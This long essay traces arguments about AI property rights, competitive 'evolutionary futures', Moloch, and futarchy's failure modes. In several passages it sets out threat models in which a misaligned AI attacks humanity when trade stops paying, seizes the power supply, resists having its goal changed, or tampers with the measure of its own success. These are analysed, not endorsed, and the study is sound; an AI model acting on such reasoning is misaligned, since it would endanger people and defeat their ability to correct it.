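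A law against deleting AIs would not reliably help, because it benefits the AI only at people's expense. For peace to last while people exploit the AI's labour, the AI must get more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they could have by leaving it alone. The total must therefore exceed 4,000, so 5,000 is enough but 3,999 is not.

Trade increases the two sides' combined payoff. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side gains 3 units of value. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. A court can enforce each small contract, but a contract not to destroy the other side is worthless because there may be no court left to hear the case after a breach.

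The model leaves out discounting: people and machines may value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but that is true only if the traders are very patient. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and an attack still yields more. Larger gains from each exchange would allow for more impatience, but repeating the exchanges is not enough by itself to secure peace.

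Salib acknowledged a related problem in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview with host Daniel Filan. If both sides can foresee a date in the near future when trade will stop being profitable, each has a reason to attack before then, and therefore to attack now. Salib said it mattered a lot that the end of trade not be obvious. Filan asked whether people should therefore avoid investigating when trade would end. Salib thought it was probably better to know, because people could then use the law to steer towards a future where trade continues. He also agreed that a large oversupply of workers could push wages down to almost nothing.

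Whether trade lasts depends on what the machines are short of. If they are short of chips, people are cheap to employ, because people don't need AI chips to stay alive. If they are short of energy, people compete with them for it, and Salib and Goldstein expect such an AI to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Goldstein (2024) announced the paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* on LessWrong. In the comments, a reader named Seth Herd asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. He expected machines eventually to do every job for less than a person needs to live on.

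Salib replied that there were no guarantees, but that people might do well even if AIs owned almost everything. He compared people in that world to South Koreans today, who are poorer than Americans but very rich by the standards of their own past.

Herd doubted that a shortage of chips or energy would protect people for long. The countries in Ricardo's theory of trade had roughly fixed populations, but an AI's owner can copy a worker as soon as there is a computer to run it on. He also saw no reason for a misaligned machine to respect human property once it could safely take it, so granting it rights might only give it time to gain power. He suggested instead granting rights to the first such machines but not to endless copies, and perhaps capping their wealth.

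In the published article, Salib and Goldstein attach duties to the rights, which would meet part of Herd's worry. An AI could lose money or its right to trade if it improved itself without human oversight or bought weapons or political influence. It would have to disclose how it used its computing power, and it would have no right to privacy or to unlimited copies. These are the kind of checkable rules that Grace had in mind, and a machine with property has something to lose by breaking them, but someone still has to enforce them. Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to machines of "moderate power", which might win a war against humanity but could not count on winning. They write that "We are dead either way" if the first candidates for rights are much stronger than that.

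The two also make an economic case in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. They argue that workers who keep what they earn try harder and invent more, and cite a study which found that the end of serfdom raised Russia's output by nearly 18 percent. They concede that AIs might consume half of everything, but argue that faster growth would eventually make up for it. If the economy grew by 5 percent a year with rights and 4 percent without them, people would be worse off for about 72 years. The comparison with serfs also holds only if an unpaid AI would hold back effort, a tendency its makers would try hard to train out of it.

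### Property without work

Guive Assadi thinks people could be safe even if nobody wants their labour. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, cites Hanson's post and gives the reason Hanson left out.

His example is Alaska, whose property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take all that property and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everybody else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks abolished most private property after 1917, the Russian economy collapsed. On this view, machines that relied on property law to deal with one another would leave human owners alone for the same reason.

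In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Filan objected that Alaskans work and trade like everyone else, so robbing them would frighten other workers. If machines robbed only those who produce nothing, productive machines would have no cause for alarm. Assadi answered that machines that are productive today will later become obsolete. They will have savings by then, and will not want a rule that lets the unproductive be robbed. Filan suspected that owners could keep upgrading an AI in ways that would not work on a human brain, so it need never become obsolete. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies.

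History supports Assadi less than he suggests. He argues that driving out the Cherokees in the 1830s did the United States great harm, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and the wars with them got worse. But the settlers' own property stayed secure, and they kept investing. The distinction they drew between themselves and the people they robbed held well enough for their purposes, and machines could draw a similar one between themselves and humans. Assadi replies that most such divisions never lead to war, and that denying AIs any rights is the surest way to make this one matter.

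He also expects rights to change how companies build AIs. If an AI can demand wages and keep them, its maker recovers the cost of training only if the AI chooses to repay it. That gives the maker a commercial reason to build an AI that wants to repay it, or not to build the AI if it doubts that the AI would.

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one machine quickly surpasses everyone, because that machine would have no partners whose trust it could lose. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, which is lower than even the sceptical Erdil's figure for the years before 2029.

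## 1998 to 2017: insiders who saw competition itself as a danger

Assadi wants to protect people by giving machines property, but he has also described how competition could leave no one in control of the future. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers ate worse and were sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over it. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it.

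Few writers had considered such a future at length. Assadi singles out Hanson, and also names Bostrom and the blogger Scott Alexander. Some of the people who first worried about AI had worked out in detail how ordinary competition could lead to disaster, so it is hard to argue that they simply thought human institutions were safe.

### A race with no property rights

Hanson announced *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a paper on interstellar colonization, to the Extropians list in March 1998, two years before he proposed futarchy. In the paper, colonists settle at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards stars further out. Hanson assumes nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whoever lands first.

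Suppose, with invented numbers, that each flight takes 100 years and one seed in a hundred survives it. Patient colonists stay at a star for 100 years, then launch 1,000 seeds and establish ten new colonies. Hasty colonists leave after 50 years, launch 100 seeds and establish one. The hasty line never grows, but each step outward takes it 150 years, compared with 200 for the patient line. After 1,800 years the hasty line has taken twelve steps and the patient line nine, so everyone at the front is hasty.

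In Hanson's model, the colonists who stay at the front use the strategy with the largest *x*/*T*, the distance covered in each step divided by the time it takes, as long as each colony leaves at least one successor on average. If colonies at the front left more than one, some colonists could give up the surplus to go faster and would pull ahead. The first colonists may have had many different aims, but only aims that keep colonists at the front survive there. Colonists who fall behind inherit the same taste for speed and hurry on, so they do not stay to build lasting civilizations. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling to charcoal and ash.

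Hanson gave an economist's explanation, that the problem starts because nobody owns the stars. When the programmer Wei Dai suggested that nearby colonists could enforce property rights, Hanson replied that such rights would slow colonization if they had any effect. Anyone who broke the rules would then get ahead of those who followed them, and the resources needed to catch the rule-breakers would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

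The paper's immediate purpose was to explain why astronomers see no aliens, and its result depends on selection acting over many generations of colonists. *Space races*, a later paper from the institute Bostrom founded at Oxford, points out that settlers who travel very far on each trip would go through few generations, so competition might lead them to behave differently.

### Minds that cannot afford hobbies

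Bostrom applied similar reasoning to the economy. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) cites Hanson's colonization race as a related danger, and its reference list begins with Hanson's proposal for betting on science. An appendix outlines the argument that Bostrom developed in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004).

Human evolution is slow because a generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and machine intelligences could rewrite themselves and copy themselves almost instantly. Some would spend part of their resources on what Bostrom called "hobbies", meaning activities that give them no competitive advantage. People value play, which presumably evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, but the activities that are useful in the future may not be ones we value, or even involve consciousness.

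Bostrom distinguished two ways the hobbyists could lose. If they start with half of all wealth and grow 3 percent richer each year, while everyone else reinvests everything and grows 5 percent richer, they own about 13 percent of the total after a century and less than a hundredth of 1 percent after five centuries. By then, though, their own wealth has grown more than two-million-fold. If the law protects their property almost perfectly, they can carry on with their hobbies while others own nearly everything. Bostrom thought that even this might count as an existential catastrophe, if most of the universe went to beings whose lives had no value. If the law does not protect them, their more efficient rivals take what they have and they die out.

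A government could help by taxing the others. In the example, while the two groups are the same size, a tax that moved one percentage point of growth from the faster group to the slower one would let both grow at 4 percent. But a neighbouring country without the tax would still grow at 5 percent and eventually overtake the country with it. Bostrom concluded that the only reliable remedy might be a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level with no outside rivals. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could allow plenty of diversity below it. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), he wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve.

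The argument leaves out that hobbyists could keep up by delaying their spending. A group that saves everything for five centuries also grows at 5 percent, and it can spend the money on music afterwards. This works only if the competition eventually ends, the savers' property is secure, and five centuries of saving do not change what they want.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described what might happen in a multipolar world, where many powers compete and none can dominate the others. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes for an online reading group, remarks that the book gave such outcomes little space. Bostrom first asked whether digital workers would enjoy their lives. In a passage that a website reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), he warned readers not to answer by imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families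 again, because workers selected for the job might love it.

Bostrom then considered whether anyone would be there to enjoy it. A firm that runs a whole simulated mind might save money by replacing parts of it with specialized programs for tasks such as arithmetic or planning. If this continued, the economy might no longer contain anything like a person. Bostrom compared this outcome to Disneyland without children, because the economy could be extremely rich and full of structures more intricate than any that exist today, yet have no one whose welfare mattered.

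Nobody knows whether efficient minds would be conscious, so Bostrom offered this as an extreme possibility. Alexander was more confident. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he wrote that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves must eliminate love, art and everything else that is not maximally productive. He added that Hanson thought such a future was not necessarily so bad, and that he had told Hanson this was crazy. They disagreed about how much of what people value would survive and how much change in their descendants' values they would accept.

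### A thousand fish farms

Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, read *Superintelligence* in the same month as Allen Ginsberg's lines about Moloch, a demon who demands sacrifices. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he used the name for the forces that keep people in a system they all hate. In one of his examples, a country has two rules, which require everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to help kill anyone who breaks or criticizes either rule. Everyone would be better off if they all stopped at once, but nobody dares to stop first, so the system can persist without a dictator. Alexander thought it useful to picture the system as an agent because doing so shows how little it resembles one.

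His main economic example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each owned by a different company and earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers the income of every farm by $1 a month, so together they wipe out their profits. A filter that solves the problem costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

Then a farmer called Steve switches off his filter. He earns $999, and everyone else earns $699. Other farmers notice and do the same. If *n* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *n* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *n*. A farmer who switches off a filter always gains $299, because he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own farm's waste. Once 400 farmers have done it, Steve earns $600, less than when everyone had a filter, and farmers who still run filters earn $300. If all thousand switch off, they are back to earning nothing.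 A farmer who then turned a filter back on alone would lose $299 a month.

Steve proposes a pact, and everyone signs except Mike. Mike now earns $999 while the others earn $699, so they begin to drop out too. Alexander first told this story in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he wrote around 2012 and reposted in 2017. In that version, the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who does not use a filter. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because waste drifts from one plot to the next. In the later essay, Alexander called this example the core of his objection to libertarianism.

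Some readers expected the farmers to cooperate without a king, and he replied that cod fishermen in Canada had kept overfishing despite warnings until the stock collapsed. That is a fair example, but some communities have cooperated. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics partly for studying villages that had managed fisheries and irrigation for generations under rules they enforced themselves. These were mostly small communities whose members could watch one another, which is harder for a thousand companies and harder still for rival countries.

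A king can make all the farmers on a lake buy filters, but countries compete too. A country that requires filters may lose business to one that does not, and a country that cuts its army to pay for hospitals may lose a war. Alexander thought life was still bearable partly because competition had not yet gone as far as it could. Employers cannot work people around the clock because they collapse, and a firm that needs human customers has to offer them something they want. He expected technology to remove such limits, especially in an economy that no longer needed human workers.

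This is why Alexander hoped for a superintelligence. Competition could corrupt or replace any ruler with a possible rival, so he wanted a machine with human values to rule the whole universe unrivalled, as a "Gardener". He took *Superintelligence* to show that this was achievable. He therefore saw a local takeoff as both the great danger and the escape from competition, depending on the winning machine's values.

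The weakness of this remedy is that nothing would remove a Gardener whose values were slightly wrong, whereas a badly run fish farm goes bankrupt and a bad government may lose an election. Alexander's case for taking the risk therefore depends on his claim that unchecked competition would eventually destroy nearly everything of value. That claim needs more support than the fish farm example provides, because competition has governed life on Earth for billions of years and produced the creatures who care about art and love.

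### When to trust a price

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky asked when an outsider can reasonably expect to know better than an institution. His answer began with share prices, which he had earlier used to describe a superintelligence. These prices are hard to beat because people can profit from correcting a mistake in either direction. If a share is too expensive, they can borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later for less.

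House prices are different because someone who sees a house worth $300,000 sell for $400,000 can refuse to buy it but has no practical way to bet against it. The price can stay too high as long as enough optimists want to buy. Yudkowsky called such a market "inexploitable", meaning that its prices may be wrong but people who know this cannot easily profit from it.

Yudkowsky's main case was the Bank of Japan. He had no training in economics, but had come to agree with economists who thought the bank was creating too little money and costing Japan trillions of dollars in lost output. An amateur could be right about this when a central bank was wrong, absurd as that sounds, because the bank's governors would not become rich by getting the policy right, and traders who thought it was wrong could not make money by correcting it. Share prices could accurately reflect the expected damage from a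 bad policy without changing the policy.

In 2013 a new governor of the Bank of Japan began to create money on a much larger scale, and Yudkowsky saw the growth that followed as evidence that the critics had been right. This is only modest evidence, because Japan's government changed its tax and spending policies in the same period, and inflation stayed below the bank's 2 percent target for most of the next decade. The argument that the bank's incentives could have left it badly wrong for years is sounder than the example, because it holds whether or not the bank was actually wrong.

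In a chapter called "Moloch's Toolbox", after Alexander's essay, Yudkowsky discussed the deaths of infants who had to be fed through a vein because their intestines did not work. The standard American formula contained soybean oil and could cause fatal liver damage. Doctors had reported much better results with a fish-oil formula sold in Europe, but American regulators did not approve it until 2018, after the book came out.

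Yudkowsky gave three general reasons why a system may leave such a problem unsolved. First, the people who make a decision may gain nothing from getting it right. An official who approves a harmful drug gets blamed, for example, but hardly anyone notices the deaths caused by a delay. Second, people who want to do better may be unable to find out how, as when parents cannot compare hospitals' death rates. Third, a system may be broken in several places, so that nobody can improve it alone. Scientists send their best work to famous journals because universities hire people who publish there, and universities rely on those journals because the best scientists publish in them. A scientist who moves to a better-run but unknown journal bears the loss alone, like a farmer who switches a filter back on.

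People in such a system may still compete fiercely. Researchers work extremely hard for grants and publications, so outsiders will not easily win these by being cleverer. Finding a neglected way to save lives may be much easier, because fewer people compete to do that.

### Better rules for the same competitors

Yudkowsky still trusted prices where people who knew better could bet a lot of money and soon find out whether they were right. The Bank of Japan's decisions did not meet this test, but Hanson's conditional markets might have brought them closer to it. Critics who were right could have made money by betting on Japan's national income under each policy, though the bank would still have needed a reason to act on the prices.

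The lake also has a market solution, if somebody can enforce it. The king could charge every farm without a filter $500 a month. Steve would then earn $499 without a filter and $700 with one, so he would turn it back on. Any charge above $299 would have the same effect. The farmers would be as selfish as before and would still compete to sell fish, but polluting the lake would no longer pay. They could also try to do without a king by signing a pact that takes effect only if all thousand agree. Mike could no longer earn $999 by refusing, because his refusal would leave everyone, including him, with nothing, but he could still refuse to sign until the others bribed him.

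Assadi reconciles these views by distinguishing between designed and undesigned competition. Competition set up for a purpose, such as an election or a market for fish, does not by itself produce an evolutionary future. The danger comes from competition that nobody designed and nobody can stop. Hanson's colonists lacked property rights, and Bostrom's hobbyists lacked a government able to tax their rivals. Someone who sees disasters as the result of bad rules can fear competition and still be enthusiastic about mechanism design, which aims to find better rules.

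The designer still has to choose what to measure. If the king charges farms that have no filter installed, all thousand will install one, but Steve can save $300 a month by leaving his switched off.

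## 2015 to 2017: why fear the machine and trust futarchy?

Steve could get away with an unused filter because the king checked the wrong thing. In April 2015 Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, asked why people who feared this kind of mistake in a machine did not fear it in a government run by betting markets.

Kaufman thought people know roughly what is good but would struggle to turn it into a number. They would have to decide how much worse it is to go blind than to lose a leg, and how a death at twelve compares with a death at eighty. Even if they wrote down a measure that looked right, the easiest ways for a powerful optimizer to raise it might not improve what people care about. Kaufman argued that AI and futarchy both put "an indifferent optimizer" to work on such a measure.

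He also wrote that the people who gave this warning about AI were "often the same people" who favoured futarchy, though he named nobody. The two groups did overlap, but only loosely. Hanson thanked both Yudkowsky and Bostrom for comments on the futarchy paper, but Yudkowsky had been wary of the idea, and Hanson did not expect one machine to outpace the whole economy. Kaufman's question is still worth answering, because whatever makes a futarchy safe with a flawed formula might also make a machine safe.

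### What might make a futarchy safer

One reader of Kaufman's post on LessWrong replied that a futarchy has "fewer degrees of freedom", meaning fewer ways to act. A superintelligence might invent a weapon or take over a factory, while speculators can only approve or reject proposals that people have written, and officials then have to carry them out.

That is a real limit, but a national law can still do a lot of damage. The program that ruined the harvest did so by setting only one number, the dose of fertilizer. Under Hanson's plan, the author of a successful proposal gets back ten times the fee, so clever people would have good reason to look for laws that score surprisingly well.

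Another reader asked for a futarchy disaster as clear as turning the universe into paperclips. Kaufman suggested compulsory "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, under a formula that rewarded human pleasure. He thought a formula based on GDP was a likelier danger, and gave the earlier example of parents paying each other for childcare. Kaufman considered GDP per person one of the best measures of how a country is doing, often better than more direct measures of welfare. But he expected a strong push to raise it would soon turn all small daily tasks into paid work. Parents who wanted to look after their own children would lose something important, though the harm would be far less severe than extinction.

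Futarchy also works at human speed. A law takes time to pass and more time to have its effects, so people have a chance to notice a mistake, whereas a superintelligence might finish before anyone understood what it was doing. The extra time helps only if people can see the harm and stop it. Parents would quickly notice that they were paying each other for nothing, but noticing is not always enough, as Alexander's example of the Canadian cod fishermen shows.

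A futarchy's speed also depends on its rules. Ralph Merkle, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, designed a version for organizations run on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Anyone could propose a bill at any time, and the bar for passing one would start very low. In *Merkle's Futarchy*, Hanson worried that speculators would not have time to study so many bills, and that bad ones would take effect before anyone could reverse them. He preferred to start with a high bar and let later bills lower it.

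### The trouble with an override

The same reader argued that people could ignore the market if it favoured a ridiculous policy. Hanson's basic rule does not allow this, because a policy becomes law once the market clearly favours it, but a cautious country could let its officials override the market.

Anders_H, another participant in the thread, objected that an override would make the prices misleading. The objection drew on an earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), which argues that a market's conditional prices show what a policy would cause only if officials commit absolutely to obeying the market.

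Suppose a policy has no effect on national welfare, which will be 0.6 if the economy booms and 0.4 if it slumps. Nobody yet knows which will happen, but officials intend to adopt the policy if they see a boom coming and block it if they see a slump coming. Traders who know this will expect welfare of 0.6 if the government adopts the policy and 0.4 if it does not. Market prices therefore make a useless policy look strongly beneficial, even though every trader has priced it correctly.

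This leaves less room for safety than the reader supposed, because the commitment that makes the prices trustworthy also stops people from ignoring them. However, the damage from overriding the market depends on what officials base their decision on. If they reject only proposals that are absurd on their face, such as compulsory wireheading, traders learn nothing about the economy from the refusal, and it does not distort the comparison. Such a narrow override would block the most alarming laws, but probably not the childcare law, which might look like an ordinary measure to help parents work.

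### A measure that voters can change

Several readers argued mainly that voters could revise the measure. They assumed that a superintelligence would receive a permanent goal, while elected representatives could keep correcting a futarchy's formula. After seeing the effects of the childcare law, for example, the representatives could change the formula to count unpaid care as well as paid care.

This protection is stronger than an override, and it also leaves speculators with no reason to defend the old formula. Hanson's design requires officials to keep calculating every old formula to settle the bets made under it, so speculators lose nothing when voters adopt a new one. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, would resist a new goal because it would then win fewer games. Some businesses would also have a reason to resist. For example, a childcare company that had grown rich on the swaps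 would surely lobby to keep them.

Revision works only if the market cannot change the measure or the people who apply it. Merkle proposed that citizens report each year, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their lives had gone, and that the total serve as the measure of welfare. Under his proposal, the market could change how the survey worked and appoint the judges. He also argued that it would be hard to justify banning a change to the measure itself if the market predicted that the change would raise the original measure.

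Hanson feared "self-supporting" changes. Suppose a law required people to sign their answers to happiness surveys and send them to their employer. Reported happiness would go up, so speculators would have to approve the law, and voters who looked at the figures afterwards would see nothing wrong. Hanson wanted voting rules that the market couldn't change and an independent judiciary to enforce them. This is fairly easy to arrange when the optimizer is a group of speculators, whose official power is limited to moving prices. A machine that can write software or persuade people has many more ways to tamper with the measure of its own success.

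Another of Kaufman's readers suggested that whoever set a goal should judge, after the deadline, whether the result counted, and could reject one that met the goal only on a technicality. The policy would still follow the price, so this avoids the problem with overrides. But traders would then be predicting what satisfies the judge, so a policy that fooled the judge would do as well as one that worked.

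Hanson later answered the worry about measures more broadly. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he pointed out that democracy also has a measure, votes, which politicians already try to game. He argued that every system has some measure that determines who wins. This is a fair defence of futarchy against democracy, but Kaufman was comparing futarchy with AI. It also leaves out how easily each measure can diverge from what people want. A speculator only has to predict what a formula will show, while a politician has to satisfy millions of voters who can change their minds for any reason, including a dislike of being gamed.

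### Paying people to cause rare events

In 2017 the AI researcher Abram Demski turned Kaufman's comparison into a research problem. In his essay "Futarchy Fix", he treated a working futarchy as an agent and asked whether it was aligned with the people it governed. He thought a misaligned futarchy would be less dangerous than a misaligned superhuman AI because it would be made of people, who could "just stop, right?" He still thought it wise to solve the problem before it arose, and hoped that work on this easier case would teach researchers something about aligning AI.

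One flaw he described is that prediction markets pay very well for correct bets on rare events, including events the trader causes. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if a factory burns down this year trades at 10 cents. An arsonist who buys it and starts the fire makes a return of 900 percent. A guard who buys the opposite contract for 90 cents and prevents the fire makes only 11 percent. Destroying things also tends to be easier than protecting them. Critics of the Policy Analysis Market had feared that terrorists could profit in the same way.

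Hanson's automatic market maker would limit how much the arsonist and the guard could make, but it would not remove the imbalance between them. With *b* set at 100 and the price at 10 cents, the arsonist could make up to 230 dollars from it, and the guard about 10.

Demski's first remedy was to make traders lock up extra money, called a reserve, which they would get back whatever happened. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of a fire is 20 percent. Without a reserve, the trader pays 10 cents for a contract they expect to be worth 20 cents on average, a return of 100 percent. If the trader must also lock up a reserve of 50 cents, they put in 60 cents and expect 70 cents back. The expected gain is still 10 cents, but the return falls to about 17 percent.

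To balance the two sides, Demski set the reserve at 1 − 2*p* dollars when the price *p* is below 50 cents, and at zero when it is above. At a price of 10 cents the reserve is 80 cents, so each side of the bet costs 90 cents. Raising the chance of fire by ten percentage points now earns the same return, about 11 percent, as lowering it by ten. But an arsonist who makes the fire certain still turns 90 cents into 1.80 dollars, a return of 100 percent. Borrowing would also defeat the scheme. Since the reserve always comes back, a lender would supply it for a small fee, and the arsonist would again need little more than 10 cents of their own.

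A second version therefore used one side's reserve to back a loan to the other. The guard pays 10 cents and collects 20 if there is no fire, but owes another 80 cents if there is one. The arsonist and the guard now both earn exactly 100 percent. The arsonist's reserve is no longer perfectly safe, because the other side may fail to pay what it owes after a fire, so outside lenders have to be more careful. Both versions also reduce what honest forecasters earn when they see an unlikely event coming.

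Hanson's welfare contracts are less exposed to this problem than contracts on single events. If traders expect a welfare score of 0.50, a saboteur who bets against it and then lowers it to 0.40 earns 20 percent, the same as a reformer who bets on it and then raises it to 0.60. Sabotage may still be easier than reform, but no payment rule can change that.

### Bets that nobody could collect

Demski's other main worry was that nobody can collect on a bet after extinction. He thought it would be a sad irony if people anxious about existential risk worked hard to set up a futarchy and then found that it neglected that risk.

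A milder version of the problem has a solution. Suppose traders agree that there is a 20 percent chance of a currency crisis that would halve what a dollar can buy. A contract that pays a dollar in the crisis pays in half-value dollars, so its price implies odds of 1 to 8 instead of 1 to 4, and it trades at about 11 cents instead of 20. If another market predicts what a dollar will be worth in the crisis, onlookers can double the odds and recover the true chance. After extinction a dollar is worth nothing, so a contract on extinction would trade at zero whether the risk was 1 percent or 90, and onlookers could not recover the true chance from its price.

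Hanson had discussed this difficulty in the futarchy paper, where he noted that any betting market's estimates are conditional on the market surviving to pay. If the resulting bias was large, he suggested, the welfare measure should include estimates of how close the country had come to destruction. For example, a policy might raise the welfare score from 0.60 to 0.63 but also raise the chance of destruction from 1 percent to 10 percent. If destruction counts as zero, the score adjusted for that risk falls from about 0.59 to 0.57, and speculators who expect it to be calculated honestly will bet against the policy.

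This shifts the difficulty to whoever estimates the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Hanson also looked for an asset that would keep its value until just before the disaster. In a 2008 conference talk he proposed tickets to a shelter, an idea he described in *Refuge Markets* and later improved in *Compare Refuge, Resort*. His example was a $2 million shelter that could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. A nearby hotel would be about as comfortable but offer no protection. Both would sell tradable tickets for particular dates.

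General wealth and interest rates should affect both prices alike, so the price of a shelter ticket in hotel tickets would indicate the risk of disaster. Tickets could also be made conditional on a policy. If a shelter ticket cost 1.5 hotel tickets without a climate programme and 1.2 with it, speculators would think the programme made a disaster less likely. One commenter expected the people in power to seize the tickets in a crisis. Hanson's later version needs only a substantial chance that the shelter will honour its tickets, as long as that chance does not depend on the policy.

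A more serious limit is that a shelter has value only in disasters it can protect against. It might work in a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but it would be little use against a superintelligence that set out to harvest the atoms in everyone's bodies. The risk of such a superintelligence would therefore hardly affect the ticket price.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises a different objection to all such schemes. People who overestimate the danger lose money every year, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until disaster strikes. The post suggests markets on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, or a conventional war involving nuclear powers. Near misses happen repeatedly and leave survivors, so people would lose money whether they overestimated or underestimated the risk. The prices would show how often near misses occur, but somebody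 would still have to judge how often a near miss becomes a disaster.

Someone who expects the world to end can also bet on it by taking the money up front. In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI had not destroyed the world by the start of 2030. These terms match a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. A borrower with expensive debts might accept them without expecting any disaster, so they are weak evidence about the risk.

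Yudkowsky's reason for the bet was partly a joke. In a comment at Econlib (2017), which hosted Caplan's blog, he explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016. He had bet that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not become president. Caplan kept winning bets, so Yudkowsky wanted to exploit "my amazing bet-losing ability" by betting on the end of the world. He added that this did not necessarily represent a strong opinion.

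Demski preferred to settle claims about doom before it happened. He pointed out that markets on physics already work this way, because they pay when a trusted journal reports a result rather than when the physical event occurs. He later suggested that anyone who claimed an extinction risk should have to supply a fairly short computer program that fitted the evidence so far and predicted disaster. An opponent would have to answer with another plausible program that showed no risk.

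Such a market could predict early what the judges would eventually decide. But it would not reward traders for being wiser than the judges, since a trader who saw a danger the judges were going to miss would lose money by betting on it.

### A veto that costs nothing

Scott Garrabrant, who later wrote about Goodhart effects with Manheim, pointed out a weakness in the refunds. A rich trader can bet heavily that a policy will turn out badly. If the bet lowers the estimate enough, the government rejects the policy and the market refunds the bet. The trader can then use the same money to block the next policy.

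In the earlier example, traders expected welfare of 0.50 with a policy and 0.45 without it. A trader who hates the policy sells until the estimate with the policy falls to 0.40. The government then rejects the policy, nobody finds out what it would have done, and the trader gets all the money back. Buying to get a bad policy adopted is riskier, because if it works, the bets count.

Hanson had argued that rich people who throw their money away "do not stay rich very long". That is usually true of foolish bets, but a blocker who succeeds never has to pay for this one. Hanson's other answer, that speculators together have far more money than any one person, still partly holds. If speculators buy enough to bring the estimate back up to 0.50, the policy passes, and the blocker loses money if the speculators were right. They might do so for a major law, but for a minor one many would not bother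 to commit large sums to a contest that pays them nothing if they lose.

This failure can happen even when nobody acts in bad faith. If everybody believes that a good policy would be a disaster, nobody tries it, so the belief is never corrected. Garrabrant was interested in the same problem in logical induction, a theory of reasoning in which simulated traders set a machine's beliefs. Suppose a machine can take either 5 dollars or 10. One of its traders bets that taking the 10 will lead to something worthless, so the machine takes the 5. Because the machine didn't take the 10, the market cancels the bet, and the trader can make it again next time.

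Paul Christiano suggested a fix based on EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown quality. Investors would put money behind policies rather than predictions. A lottery would pick one policy, with each policy's chance equal to its share of the money. Afterwards, the backers of the chosen policy would pay the backers of the others an amount that depended on how far the result fell short of the best possible one.

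Suppose policy A has 60 dollars behind it and would fall 0.3 short of the best possible result, while policy B has 40 dollars behind it and would fall 0.5 short. One way to set the payments is for each dollar behind the policy not chosen to earn half the chosen policy's shortfall. If the lottery picks A, its backers pay 15 cents on each of B's 40 dollars, or 6 dollars. If it picks B, its backers pay 25 cents on each of A's 60 dollars, or 15 dollars. A's backers therefore have a 60 percent chance of losing 6 dollars and a 40 percent chance of gaining 15, for an average gain of 2.40 dollars. Over many decisions, money tends to move towards the people who back better policies.

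A blocker now has to put money behind a rival policy and may lose some of it. The blocker also can't reduce A's chance to zero while anyone else backs it, so the country will sometimes try A and learn how well it works. But in this example the country adopts the worse policy 40 percent of the time, which would be a terrible way to decide about anything that might cause extinction. Christiano also acknowledged that investing would be quite risky even for someone who knew exactly what would happen. He proposed running ordinary conditional markets alongside the lottery and using their predictions only to reduce the effect of luck on the payments.

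A weaker kind of lottery would make the refund problem worse. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) considers a scheme in which a coin toss decides 1 percent of cases, and only the bets in those cases count. In the rest, officials take the prices as advice and the market refunds everyone. In its example, a contractor called Pork, Inc. bids up its own price to beat a better rival. If officials pick the higher price 80 percent of the time, Pork wins the contract and gets its money back in about 79 percent of all cases, and risks its money in half a percent. It could afford to put up nearly 160 times what the contract is worth.

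Christiano's design gives no refunds, so this would cost Pork more, but it could still buy a better chance of winning. Suppose Pork puts 900 dollars behind itself and its rival's backers have 100. Pork then wins nine times in ten. If its work falls 0.5 short, it owes the backers 25 dollars under the payments used above, so it still profits whenever the contract brings in more than that.

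## 2016 to 2026: markets built into AI designs

Garrabrant came across the problem of refunded bets in a theory that uses a market as a model of thought. People who bet on an election are unsure what will happen, whereas mathematicians are often unsure of things that already follow from what they know, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. They could settle this by calculation alone, but that takes time.

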